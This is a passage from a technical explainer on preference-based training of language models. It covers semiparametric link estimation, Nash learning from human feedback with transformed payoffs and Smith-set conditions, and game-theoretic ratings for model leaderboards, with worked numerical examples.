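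Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between losses that compare the two responses in a pair, as both DPO and IPO do, and losses that raise or lower each response's score separately. The pairwise losses generally did better with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B. A well-chosen penalty and learning rate may therefore achieve much of what the bounded transform was meant to achieve, which would make IPO most useful to developers who cannot tune extensively.

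## Learning the link function from the data

Developers who accept that each response has a score, but see no reason for the link to be logistic, can estimate the link along with the scores. Semiparametric preference optimisation (SPO), a family of training methods introduced in December 2025, does this for language models. "Semiparametric" means that the policy has parameters as usual, while the link function F can be any increasing function.

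### From the best policy to a single index

SPO uses a constrained version of the RLHF objective. Instead of choosing the penalty strength τ, the developer sets a budget for how far the policy may move from the reference policy, on average over prompts, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward within that budget. If KL divergence measures the distance, the solution π* has the familiar form

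π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where τ is now whatever value uses up the budget, and Z depends on the prompt but not on the response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is r(y) − r(z) = τ · h*(y, z), where h* is the quantity h from the DPO loss, calculated for the best policy. The general score model then becomes

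P(y beats z) = F(τ · h*(y, z))

DPO makes the same substitution with a logistic F. SPO does not assume a form for F and combines it with τ into one unknown increasing function, G(u) = F(τu).

Suppose the policy class, meaning all the policies the network can represent, contains π*. Then some setting of the network's parameters produces h*, and the prompt and the two responses affect the verdict only through this one number. Econometricians call this a single-index model and have studied versions with an unknown link function since the early 1980s. They usually wanted to estimate the parameters inside the index, whereas SPO only has to estimate the policy, which is easier to identify.

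### How much of the reward matters

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a and adding a constant b does not change the best policy within a budget. With the penalty rescaled to aτ,

exp((a · r(y) + b) / (aτ)) = exp(r(y)/τ) · exp(b/(aτ))

and the last factor disappears into Z. The policy is the same as before, so it also uses the same budget. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are therefore equivalent to rewards of 7, 17 and 27. The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, but a must be the same for all of them.

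Even with a fixed KL budget, the final policy depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. In the earlier example with three equally likely responses and a budget of about 0.27, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 per cent, while rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give 12, 19 and 69 per cent. SPO therefore has to learn these relative sizes, and its theory bounds the error in the final policy by a constant times the error in h, measured after the best choice of scale and shift.

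### When comparisons identify the gaps

Suppose a different policy, with index h, explains the preferences as well as π* does by using a different curve. Then h* must equal m(h) for some increasing function m. Score gaps add up, so for any three responses to a prompt the gap from the first to the third is the sum of the two gaps between neighbours. This holds for both h and h*, which requires

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

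where u and v are the two neighbouring gaps under h. If u and v take enough different values, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines through zero. So h equals h* up to scale, and the two policies are the same once each has been adjusted to the budget.

When each prompt has only two possible responses, there is no second gap to add to the first. The only constraint is that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap, and many curved functions m satisfy it. The theorem therefore requires at least three possible responses per prompt, though judges do not have to compare all three. A dataset with one pair per prompt can qualify if every pair of responses had some chance of being selected.

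The gaps between scores must also vary almost continuously. Suppose that, for one prompt, response A beats B in 60 per cent of judgements, B beats C in 70 per cent and A beats C in 80 per cent. Some increasing curve fits these rates exactly whenever the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between B and C, so B's score can lie anywhere between A's score and the midpoint of A's and C's. Only data from many prompts with different gaps can narrow this range, and only if we assume that all the prompts share one curve.

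Statisticians who rank a fixed set of items have also used variation in the measured circumstances of each contest, such as which team plays at home. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) add these variables to the score difference. To identify the scores, at least one variable must be continuous and range widely enough to outweigh both the score gap and the noise. In their toy example, the score gap is 1, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and the variable lies either between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2. The variable then determines the result of every contest, so any score gap between 0 and 1 would give the same results. If the variable could take any value from −5 to 5, contests with values near zero would reveal the gap.

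### Three ways to train the policy

Let h be the value of h(y, z) under the policy being trained, and let I be 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if z won.

PSPO, the profiled version, fits an increasing curve alongside the policy. It chooses both to maximise the likelihood:

average of I · log G(h) + (1 − I) · log(1 − G(h))

To find the best curve for a given policy, the algorithm sorts the comparisons by h and, wherever the share of wins falls as h rises, pools the neighbouring comparisons and gives them their common average. For example, sorted verdicts of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become a curve with values 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Training alternates between refitting this curve and adjusting the policy. The theory guarantees that PSPO's policy approaches π* as data accumulate, but gives no rate of convergence. The curve's flat steps also provide little gradient for training a neural network.

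OSPO, the orthogonalised version, uses the same likelihood but replaces G with a regression estimate. At each value u, the estimate is the share of wins among comparisons whose h is close to u, with the closest ones given the most weight. The estimated curve does not have to be increasing. Its error enters the bound on the policy's error roughly as a square, so its contribution soon becomes negligible if the link is smooth enough. Reversing the sign of h mirrors the estimated curve and leaves the objective unchanged, so training might produce a policy that favours the worse responses. This can be corrected by checking after training whether h correlates positively with the verdicts, and reversing its sign if not.

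RSPO, the ranking version, avoids estimating a curve by maximising the probability that a randomly chosen comparison that y won has a higher h than a randomly chosen one that y lost. Under any increasing link, a higher h* means a higher chance of winning, so no index can order the comparisons better than h*. If F is symmetric and s = h(winner, loser), the objective becomes the share of pairs of comparisons i and j for which s_i + s_j is positive. This is more informative than counting how often the policy ranks the winner above the loser, which would use only the sign of each s.

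A count of this kind changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot optimise it. In practice RSPO uses a smooth substitute called pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO), which minimises

average over i and j of log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j)))

With τ = 1, DPO averages log(1 + exp(−s_i)) over single comparisons. PoP-DPO is therefore easy to add to existing code, but it reintroduces the logistic function, and RSPO's guarantee holds only for the exact count.

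For simple policy classes, the upper bounds on the error of OSPO and RSPO both shrink about as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For complex classes, these rates can differ greatly. In one such case, OSPO's bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) and RSPO's like n^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO. Actual errors may be smaller than these bounds.

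All three methods finish by choosing τ so that the policy meets the budget on a sample of prompts. This step needs no judgements.

### Tests with simulated judges

Two experiments compared these methods with DPO. In both, a known reward generated the verdicts through the curve

½ · σ(k(u − s)) + ½ · σ(k(u + s))

where u is the reward gap, σ is the logistic function and k is a constant. With s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic link. A larger s creates a plateau near 50 per cent, where judges hardly distinguish between responses of similar quality. Such a curve could easily arise in practice. If a judge follows the logistic model but adds a bonus s to whichever response comes first, averaging over both orders produces exactly this mixture.

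The synthetic experiment had 10 possible actions, prompts made of 20 random numbers, and k = 4. Each run trained a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons, and every setting had 1,000 runs. At the largest shift, s = 1.5, a reward gap of 1 gives a win rate of 56 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 94 per cent. A logistic fit to these two rates would make the second gap more than eleven times as large as the first.

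All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s grew, DPO achieved less reward within a KL budget of 0.2. RSPO, in its PoP-DPO form, also declined, though somewhat less at small shifts. PSPO stayed roughly level but did less well overall. OSPO did best at every value of s.

The other experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored them in place of people. The mixture curve, now with k = 1, turned the score differences into simulated verdicts. The methods again performed similarly with a logistic link, but DPO deteriorated as the shift grew. The SPO methods were more robust. This time PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy.

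The language model result is only a rough indication, because it comes from four repetitions, an evaluation on 64 prompts from the training set, and default runs of just 25 updates on 16 comparisons each. PSPO and OSPO also needed 5 per cent of the logistic curve mixed in to keep training stable. In both experiments each response had a single true score and every prompt shared one curve, so the tests show that a wrong link can harm DPO when the rest of the model is right, but they do not measure how far human judgements depart from the logistic.

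### Voting on the direction of each update

A developer can also avoid estimating the link function by learning only which of two policies is better. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates several batches of responses from the old and the new policy. A judge picks the better batch in each pair. If the new policy wins most votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. An increasing link with F(0) = ½ preserves the sign of a difference in quality, so the developer doesn't need to know its shape.

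Comparing batches matters because a majority of single comparisons can favour the worse policy. In the earlier example from *AnyRank*, the policy with the lower average score wins 70 per cent of single comparisons. If the judge compares the average scores of batches of five, the policy with the higher average wins 83 per cent of the time.

Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve, up to an error that shrinks with more votes per update and larger batches. The method needs fresh judgements at every update, and they acknowledge that people may struggle to assess a large batch as a whole. Their error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a serious limitation for models with billions of them.

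### A distribution for each response

Single-index methods apply one curve to every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes this by learning a separate distribution of quality for each response. The probability that y beats z is the chance that a random draw from y's distribution exceeds an independent draw from z's:

P(y beats z) = ∫ p_y(s) · [∫ p_z(t) dt, over t below s] ds

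If every response's utility has the same Gumbel distribution, shifted by the response's score r(y), the model is the random-utility form of the Bradley–Terry model. If the distributions can differ in shape, the preference probabilities need not come from any link function.

The practical version replaces the integrals with sums over ratings from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and its probabilities for the nine digits are rescaled to sum to one, giving a distribution over ratings for that response. Training raises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. Equal ratings count as a win for neither response, so two responses with identical uniform distributions each beat the other 44 per cent of the time. The final reward is the average rating.

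This last step discards much of what the distributions can express. Suppose that A's rating is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. The distributions can represent this cycle, which no link function can. But all three responses receive the same reward, because each has an average rating of 5.

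The averages also depend on the spacing of the ratings, which pairwise verdicts cannot determine. If the top rating were worth 12 points instead of 9, A would average 6 and rank first, although no preference probability would change. Ranking by averages therefore still requires a convention about the size of the gaps, which here comes from the rating scale instead of the link.

Replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered performance by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent across benchmarks. On a role-playing test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the new loss scored 68.1, against 66.3 for Bradley–Terry and 67.9 for Bradley–Terry with an added margin. Labelling responses as good, normal or bad and tying each label to a third of the rating scale raised the score to 70.2. These labels give the ratings a meaning that comparisons alone cannot. With only one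 verdict per pair, training pushes the winner's ratings towards 9 and the loser's towards 1, so a narrow distribution does not necessarily mean that judges agree.

### The price of an unknown link

SPO does not assume a logistic link, but it still assumes that each response has one score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. It also assumes that the noise in judgements does not depend on the prompt. Suppose the same difference in quality leads to a 90 per cent win rate on prompts with checkable answers and a 60 per cent win rate on requests for poems. A single curve must treat the difference on the checkable prompts as larger, so the trained policy would change too much on those prompts and too little on the poems. Giving each prompt its own unknown curve would avoid this error, but the data would then generally determine only which response is better, not by how much.

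The guarantees also require that the network can represent π*. If it cannot, the three learners may learn different approximations, and the theorems do not bound how far these are from the best policy.

Ranking with an unknown link sometimes takes few extra judgements. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) finds that, for most sets of scores, knowing the link saves few comparisons when the task is only to rank the items and no preference probability is close to zero. Estimating the probabilities themselves can also take few extra judgements. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, assuming only strong stochastic transitivity allows estimates whose average squared error falls roughly as 1/n for n items, while weaker forms of transitivity allow no meaningful estimate. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design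 for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, note that this rate is only logarithmic factors worse than the rate for a known link, provided that judges compare all pairs or a random selection of them.

The cost is much higher when the compared pairs are few and fixed. With a known link, any connected set of pairs eventually determines every score. Without one, unlimited judgements may not be enough, just as A and B in the earlier sparse example could come out in either order. Pananjady and colleagues quantify the problem. If α is the size of the largest group of items with no comparisons among them, the average squared error in the preference probabilities is, in the worst case, at least

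α(α − 1) / (4n²)

If an evaluation compares 99 models only with a single baseline, n is 100, α is 99 and the bound is 0.243. This is only slightly below 0.25, the largest squared error possible when predicting 50 per cent for every pair.

In the worst case, the link is step-shaped, and every model better than the baseline beats it equally often. If the link rises strictly, the models can be ranked by their win rates against the baseline, but those rates don't determine how often one model would beat another. Pananjady and colleagues also show that, for many common designs, randomly assigning items to places in the design makes accurate estimates possible. Randomly sampled training responses come closer to this random assignment than a leaderboard that matches models of similar strength.

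## Replacing scores with the equilibrium of a game

The methods so far either give each response a score or average its results against whichever opponents the developer samples. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead proposed a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. Training looks for a policy that no opponent can beat. That policy may mix several responses, which gives the method a way to handle preference cycles.

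### Two policies and one judge

Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that a judge prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. Nash learning solves

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Either player can win half the time by copying the other's policy, so the value of the game is ½. A solution π, called an equilibrium policy, wins at least half the time against every opponent. IPO has the same payoff but a fixed opponent.

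If one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, Bradley–Terry ranked red first although three people liked blue best. The equilibrium policy always answers blue, because blue beats both red and green by three votes to two.

Now suppose that A beats B in 60 per cent of judgements, B beats C in 70 per cent and C beats A in 90 per cent. No scores can represent this cycle under any link function. Any single response would lose to one of the others, so the equilibrium policy has to mix. Its shares a, b and c must leave every response exactly even against it, since an opponent would otherwise switch to whichever did better. Measuring each win rate from 50 per cent, this requires

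- for A: 0.1 · b = 0.4 · c
- for B: 0.2 · c = 0.1 · a
- for C: 0.4 · a = 0.2 · b

The solution is a = 0.29, b = 0.57 and c = 0.14. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A loses heavily to C, so the policy has to play B, which beats C, often enough to offset those losses.

The equilibrium nearly reverses the ranking by average win rate. C has the highest Borda score (60 per cent, against 55 for B and 35 for A), so a Bradley–Terry fit would put C first, but C has the smallest share of the equilibrium policy. C's high average comes from its wins against A, which a sensible opponent plays only some of the time.

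Munos and colleagues argue that mixing also better reflects disagreement between people. In their example, three groups of equal size create a symmetric cycle among three responses, and the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. If the first group shrinks from 33.3 to 32.3 per cent of the population, the shares become 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 per cent. RLHF without a penalty would then always give the first response, and would switch entirely to the second if the group grew slightly instead. The equilibrium changes smoothly here because the majority preference between each pair of responses stays the same, but it can jump when one of those preferences reverses.

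Voting theorists call this solution the maximal lottery. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed it and studied it in detail in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that it coincides with unpenalised Nash learning on a single prompt with finitely many responses, and that it has strong welfare guarantees. It can be computed by linear programming. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) points out that it is unique whenever an odd number of voters have strict preferences.

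### A preference model without a single score

Nash learning needs a preference probability for every pair of responses that the policies might produce. Munos and colleagues train a network to predict this probability from the prompt and both responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions do not depend on how often judges compared each pair. The best-fitting reward does depend on this when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With limited data, the network will be less accurate on pairs unlike those the judges saw.

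A network of this kind has to run once for every pair. It can also give different answers when the two responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by running the network once per response and giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, responses with vectors (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂) have the pair score

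s = u₁ · v₂ − u₂ · v₁

and the probability that the first beats the second is σ(s), the logistic function of s. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If every response's second coordinate is 1, then s = u₁ − v₁ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The general model therefore keeps the logistic curve but drops the requirement that log-odds be a difference between two scores.

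The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.405) for B and (−2.09, −2.20) for C reproduce the cycle above. The value of s is 0.405 for A and B, which gives 60 per cent, 0.847 for B and C, which gives 70 per cent, and 2.20 for C and A, which gives 90 per cent. Two dimensions are enough for any three responses. Larger tables may need more, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can represent any set of pair scores with enough dimensions.

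With enough dimensions, the model can fit any table of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This makes it harder to contradict, so its value depends on how well it predicts new judgements. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences that they constructed, where Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing. This confirms that the model can learn a cycle, but not that cycles are common. They also found that it consistently outperformed a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench, which is stronger evidence because this standard test of reward models was not built around cycles.

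### Training towards the equilibrium

In practice, each player also pays a penalty τ · KL(policy, reference policy). Munos and colleagues prove that this penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy π* satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*) / τ)

This is the formula for IPO's optimum, except that the opponent is the trained policy. The table shows both formulas applied to the cycle, with a uniform reference policy and, for IPO, uniformly sampled opponents.

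| Method | Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Nash learning | 0.1 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Nash learning | 0.01 | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| Nash learning | none | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| IPO | 0.1 | 10% | 38% | 52% |

Under a strong penalty, both players stay close to the reference policy, so the ranking follows average win rates against that policy and C is narrowly ahead. The equilibrium departs from this ranking only as the penalty weakens. At τ = 0.1, Nash learning already favours B, while IPO still favours C.

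Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward, because each improvement changes the opponent. Simple self-play can circle around the solution, and the usual remedy of averaging over all past policies would mean storing many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by playing against a blend m of the current and reference policies:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

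new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m))

where η is the step size. They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, and that its KL divergence after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 takes about 80 steps at τ = 1 and about 8,000 at τ = 0.1. The proof treats the policy as a table with one entry per response, which a language model is not.

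Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, whose opponent was mostly the current policy mixed with a little of the original model, beat an RLHF model in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9 per cent against the same RLHF model, and training only against the original model won 14.8 per cent. The choice of opponent mattered a great deal, but the comparison with RLHF is less informative, as they acknowledge, because the two approaches used different learned models of the judge and nobody tuned the settings carefully.

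### Transforming the payoff

The payoff need not be the preference probability itself. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace it with Ψ(P(y beats z)), the preference transform from ΨPO, and ask which transforms give sensible results. The first player maximises the transformed payoff, the second minimises it, and the trained model follows the first player's policy. Their setting has no penalty and no ties between different responses.

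For the cycle, the transform changes only the equilibrium shares. Under the logit, the margins 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become log-odds of 0.405, 0.847 and 2.197, which go into the same equations. A step function at ½ makes all three margins equal.

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Logit | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Step at ½ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Shi, Liu and colleagues give exact conditions for three properties. The conditions for the second and third properties assume that Ψ is continuous at ½, and the condition for the second also assumes that the first property holds.

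| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| The policy plays only the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| The policy mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| The policy plays only responses in the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |

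These results generalise earlier ones for the identity payoff from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025).

**Condorcet winners.** Always playing the Condorcet winner gives a payoff of at least Ψ(½) against any opponent. Any other policy gives less than Ψ(½) against an opponent who always plays the Condorcet winner, so the Condorcet winner is the only solution. The condition is also necessary, as an example with two responses shows. If winning by some majority gave a lower payoff than a draw, the opponent would answer the winner with the loser, and the first player would then do better by switching to the loser too.

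The condition is weak, since Ψ doesn't have to be increasing and winning doesn't even need a higher payoff than a draw. The choice of transform therefore matters less than it did in ΨPO. In the earlier example with win rates of 55, 90 and 99 per cent, ΨPO ranked A first under the identity and B first under the logit, whereas the equilibrium of the game puts all its probability on A under both. The equilibrium also still selects the Condorcet winner when a learned preference model is badly calibrated, provided that the model gets every majority right.

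**Mixing.** If there is no Condorcet winner, the solution must mix several responses. Suppose instead that it plays only one. The first player could copy the opponent's policy and earn an average of ½ · [Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t)] over pairs of responses, which is at least Ψ(½) under the second condition. The solution must therefore guarantee at least Ψ(½). But some other response beats the one it plays, and an opponent who plays that response holds the payoff below Ψ(½), which is a contradiction.

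Under the third condition, the solution plays only responses in the Smith set. Copying the opponent's policy gives either player a payoff of exactly Ψ(½), so that is the value of the game. Suppose the solution plays some responses inside the Smith set and some outside it. The opponent can play the same policy restricted to the Smith set and rescaled. The solution's responses inside the set then have an average payoff of Ψ(½), and those outside have a lower one, so its total payoff is below the value of the game. If the solution plays no responses from the Smith set, any member of the set beats it.

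The identity satisfies the third condition, and so does the logit as long as no preference probability is 0 or 1. Once Ψ(½) is subtracted, the condition means that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the payoff. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Fishburn had already in 1984 allowed any function of the majority margin that has this property.

### How a bad transform picks a loser

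Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90 per cent of judgements, and that all three beat D in 60 per cent. The Smith set is A, B and C. With either the identity or the logit link, the equilibrium strategy plays each of these three a third of the time and never plays D.

Now let Ψ(t) = log t. This meets the first condition, but 0.9 and 0.1 give log 0.9 + log 0.1 = −2.41, which is less than 2 log ½ = −1.39. Against A, an even mix of A, B and C earns

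(log 0.5 + log 0.9 + log 0.1) / 3 = −1.03

and by symmetry it earns the same against B and C. D earns log 0.4 = −0.92 against each of them. When the opponent mixes A, B and C evenly, D is therefore the best reply, and the opponent has no better answer to D than these three. The equilibrium policy plays only D, which loses to every other response.

The logarithm penalises a heavy defeat much more than it rewards a large victory. Each response in the cycle can lose heavily, while D loses every contest narrowly. With D's losses fixed at 60 per cent, the logarithm still gives the even mix of A, B and C when the majorities in the cycle are 80 per cent, but the policy plays only D once they reach about 85 per cent. Shi, Liu and colleagues use this four-response pattern to prove that the mixing condition is necessary, because as D's losses shrink towards 50 per cent, even a small violation of the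 condition makes D the solution.

A transform can also fail by rewarding large victories more than it penalises heavy defeats, as Ψ(t) = −log(1 − t) does. This transform meets the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose we add two responses, E and F, so that D, E and F also form a cycle at 90 per cent, and each of A, B and C beats each of D, E and F in 60 per cent of judgements. The equilibrium policy then plays D, E or F about 18 per cent of the time, although all three lie outside the Smith set.

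Step functions are an exception, because they are not continuous at ½. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that a step function keeps the policy inside the Smith set whenever a win has a higher payoff than a draw and a draw has a higher payoff than a loss, even if a loss lowers the payoff ten times as much as a win raises it. D then gains nothing from losing narrowly, because every loss has the same payoff.

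The third condition doesn't determine which members of the Smith set the policy plays. With three responses in a cycle, the policy plays all three under every transform that meets the condition. With four, the responses it plays can depend on the transform. Suppose that A beats B and C beats D in 90 per cent of judgements, while A beats C, B beats C, B beats D and D beats A in 80 per cent. All four responses are then in the Smith set.

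| Payoff | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 30% | 30% | 0 | 40% |
| Logit | 44% | 0 | 28% | 28% |
| Step at ½ | 33% | 33% | 0 | 33% |

Under the identity, C wins slightly less than half the time against the mixture of A, B and D, so the policy excludes it. The logit gives more weight to C's 90 per cent win rate over D, so the policy includes C and excludes B. A developer who replaces scores with a game therefore still has to choose a transform, although that choice can no longer displace a Condorcet winner.

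### When the two orderings do not sum to one

The third condition also applies to errors in the preference model, which act like a transform of the true probabilities. The condition requires the predictions for "y beats z" and "z beats y" to add up to one. Shi, Liu and colleagues point out that several preference models used in practice, including the one in Munos and colleagues' work, do not guarantee this.

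The failure can matter when the model has position bias. Suppose the model multiplies the odds of whichever response comes first by 1.5, and the trained policy's response always comes first. If the two responses are identical, the model then predicts that the first wins 60 per cent of the time. Let A, B and C form a cycle at 90 per cent again, and let each beat D in 52 per cent of judgements. Against each of A, B and C, the model predicts that D wins 58.1 per cent of the time and an even mix of the three wins 55.8 per cent, and the equilibrium policy plays only D.

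Position bias that an evaluator might dismiss as noise can completely change the result of a game, at least when strong cycles and narrow majorities occur together. Averaging the model's predictions over both orders fixes this, because the two averages add up to one by construction and the bias no longer reverses any majority. Zhang and colleagues' vector model does not need this step.

### Why the game cannot match a target distribution

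If three people in five prefer the first of two responses, any game that meets the Condorcet condition gives that response every time. Such a game therefore does not suit a developer who wants output probabilities to match people's preferences, which under Bradley–Terry means making the probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)). A mixed solution appears only when majorities form a cycle, so it does not generally protect minority preferences.

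Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that no smooth transform solves this problem. Let q be the target distribution over n responses. The payoff is f(q_i/q_j) when response i is compared with a different response j, and a constant C when a response is compared with itself. This form covers the Bradley–Terry model, where the odds that one response beats another equal the ratio of their target probabilities. Neither C nor f may depend on q or n, because a language model has an enormous number of possible responses and nobody knows the total.

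For q to be the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every response j:

sum over i ≠ j of q_i · f(q_i/q_j) + C · q_j = the same value for all j

With at least five responses, shifting a little probability between two of them while holding the rest fixed shows that f must have the form

f(x) = a · log x + k + d/x

Substituting this into the previous equation leaves two terms that vary with j, −a · log q_j and (d(n − 1) + C − k) · q_j. They can stay constant for every target only if a = 0 and d(n − 1) + C = k. The second equation must hold for every n, so d = 0 and C = k. Every payoff is then the same constant, so every policy is a solution.

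The theorem covers games without a penalty. If Bradley–Terry holds, the logit payoff is r(y) − r(z), and the penalised equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(y)/τ), as RLHF does. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, this matches the target. The match requires both the penalty and Bradley–Terry, and when Bradley–Terry holds, the penalised game adds nothing to RLHF.

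### A Markov chain instead of a game

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider Nash learning unduly pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. Their alternative repeatedly replaces a response with one that judges tend to prefer. From a current response x, the chain moves to y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y))

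where U(x, y) measures how strongly judges prefer y to x. The aligned policy is the distribution that the chain settles into, however it starts.

If U is the log-odds and the reference policy is uniform, the chain in the first cycle moves from A to C 84 per cent of the time, moves to B 6 per cent, and otherwise stays at A. The table compares the chain's long-run shares with two other methods that use the same log-odds, each with τ = 1.

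| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds as a single reward | 16.8% | 35.4% | 47.9% |
| Nash learning | 18.9% | 44.5% | 36.6% |
| Markov chain | 23.8% | 39.8% | 36.5% |

Both methods that keep the pairwise structure put B first, while the single reward puts C first. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two methods approximately agree whenever preferences are close to a score model. They measure the distance between U and the nearest function of the form g(x) + f(y). If this distance is zero, as it is for log-odds under Bradley–Terry, the chain reaches the RLHF solution in one step. If it is small, the chain and Nash learning agree to first order. In both, the first step is nearly RLHF, and the second makes most of the correction for cycles. A developer whose judges are nearly consistent could therefore stop after two rounds with little loss.

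### Equilibrium ratings for leaderboards

The same game can rate whole models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) recommends maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents, partly because adding exact copies of an agent does not affect the others. In the earlier Paris example, adding a second food description changed the top of the Bradley–Terry ranking from romance to art. Before the addition, the maximal lottery gives romance 40 per cent, art 20 and food 40. Afterwards, the two food descriptions share food's 40 per cent, and romance and art keep the same shares.

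Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies, unlike exact copies, can change the lottery however close they are to the original. If A beats B in 50.1 per cent of judgements, the lottery always plays A. Adding a near-copy of A that beats A but loses to B, each time in 50.1 per cent of judgements, creates a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery plays each of the three a third of the time. The proof in *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) has the same structure, with a new option raising the share of an existing one from zero to a third. With real votes, margins this small would mostly be sampling error.

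A probability share is also an awkward rating, because B's 57 per cent in the first cycle doesn't mean that B is better than A or C. Nash averaging, a 2018 method, instead rates each model by its expected result against the equilibrium. All three models in the cycle then score 50 per cent. In the four-response example, D scores 40 per cent, below A, B and C.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging to games with more players. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score on the task minus the rival's, and the task player earns the size of that difference, so it favours tasks that separate the models. The solution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over the three choices from which no player gains by switching to one fixed choice. A model's rating is what a player would gain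 by always switching to it, which is never more than zero. Many such equilibria can exist, so the method selects the one that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique and that adding copies of a model or a task does not change them.

The method produced a four-way tie for first place on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. The tied models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each had its own strengths, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Chatbot Arena's data did not suit the method because each Arena prompt compares only two models, while the game requires every model's result on every task.

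Arena votes do suit a two-player lottery. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed one in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* after grouping the votes by prompt language. The lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although some language groups preferred other models. For the five most contested pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about the winner 42 to 47 per cent of the time.

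The paper uses two invented groups to show how sensitive the lottery can be to the mix of users. In each pairing of three models, 80 per cent of English speakers prefer the lower-numbered model. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that 80 per cent of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If 51 per cent of users are English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets the whole lottery. If 49 per cent are, the majority preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get 49.5 per cent each.

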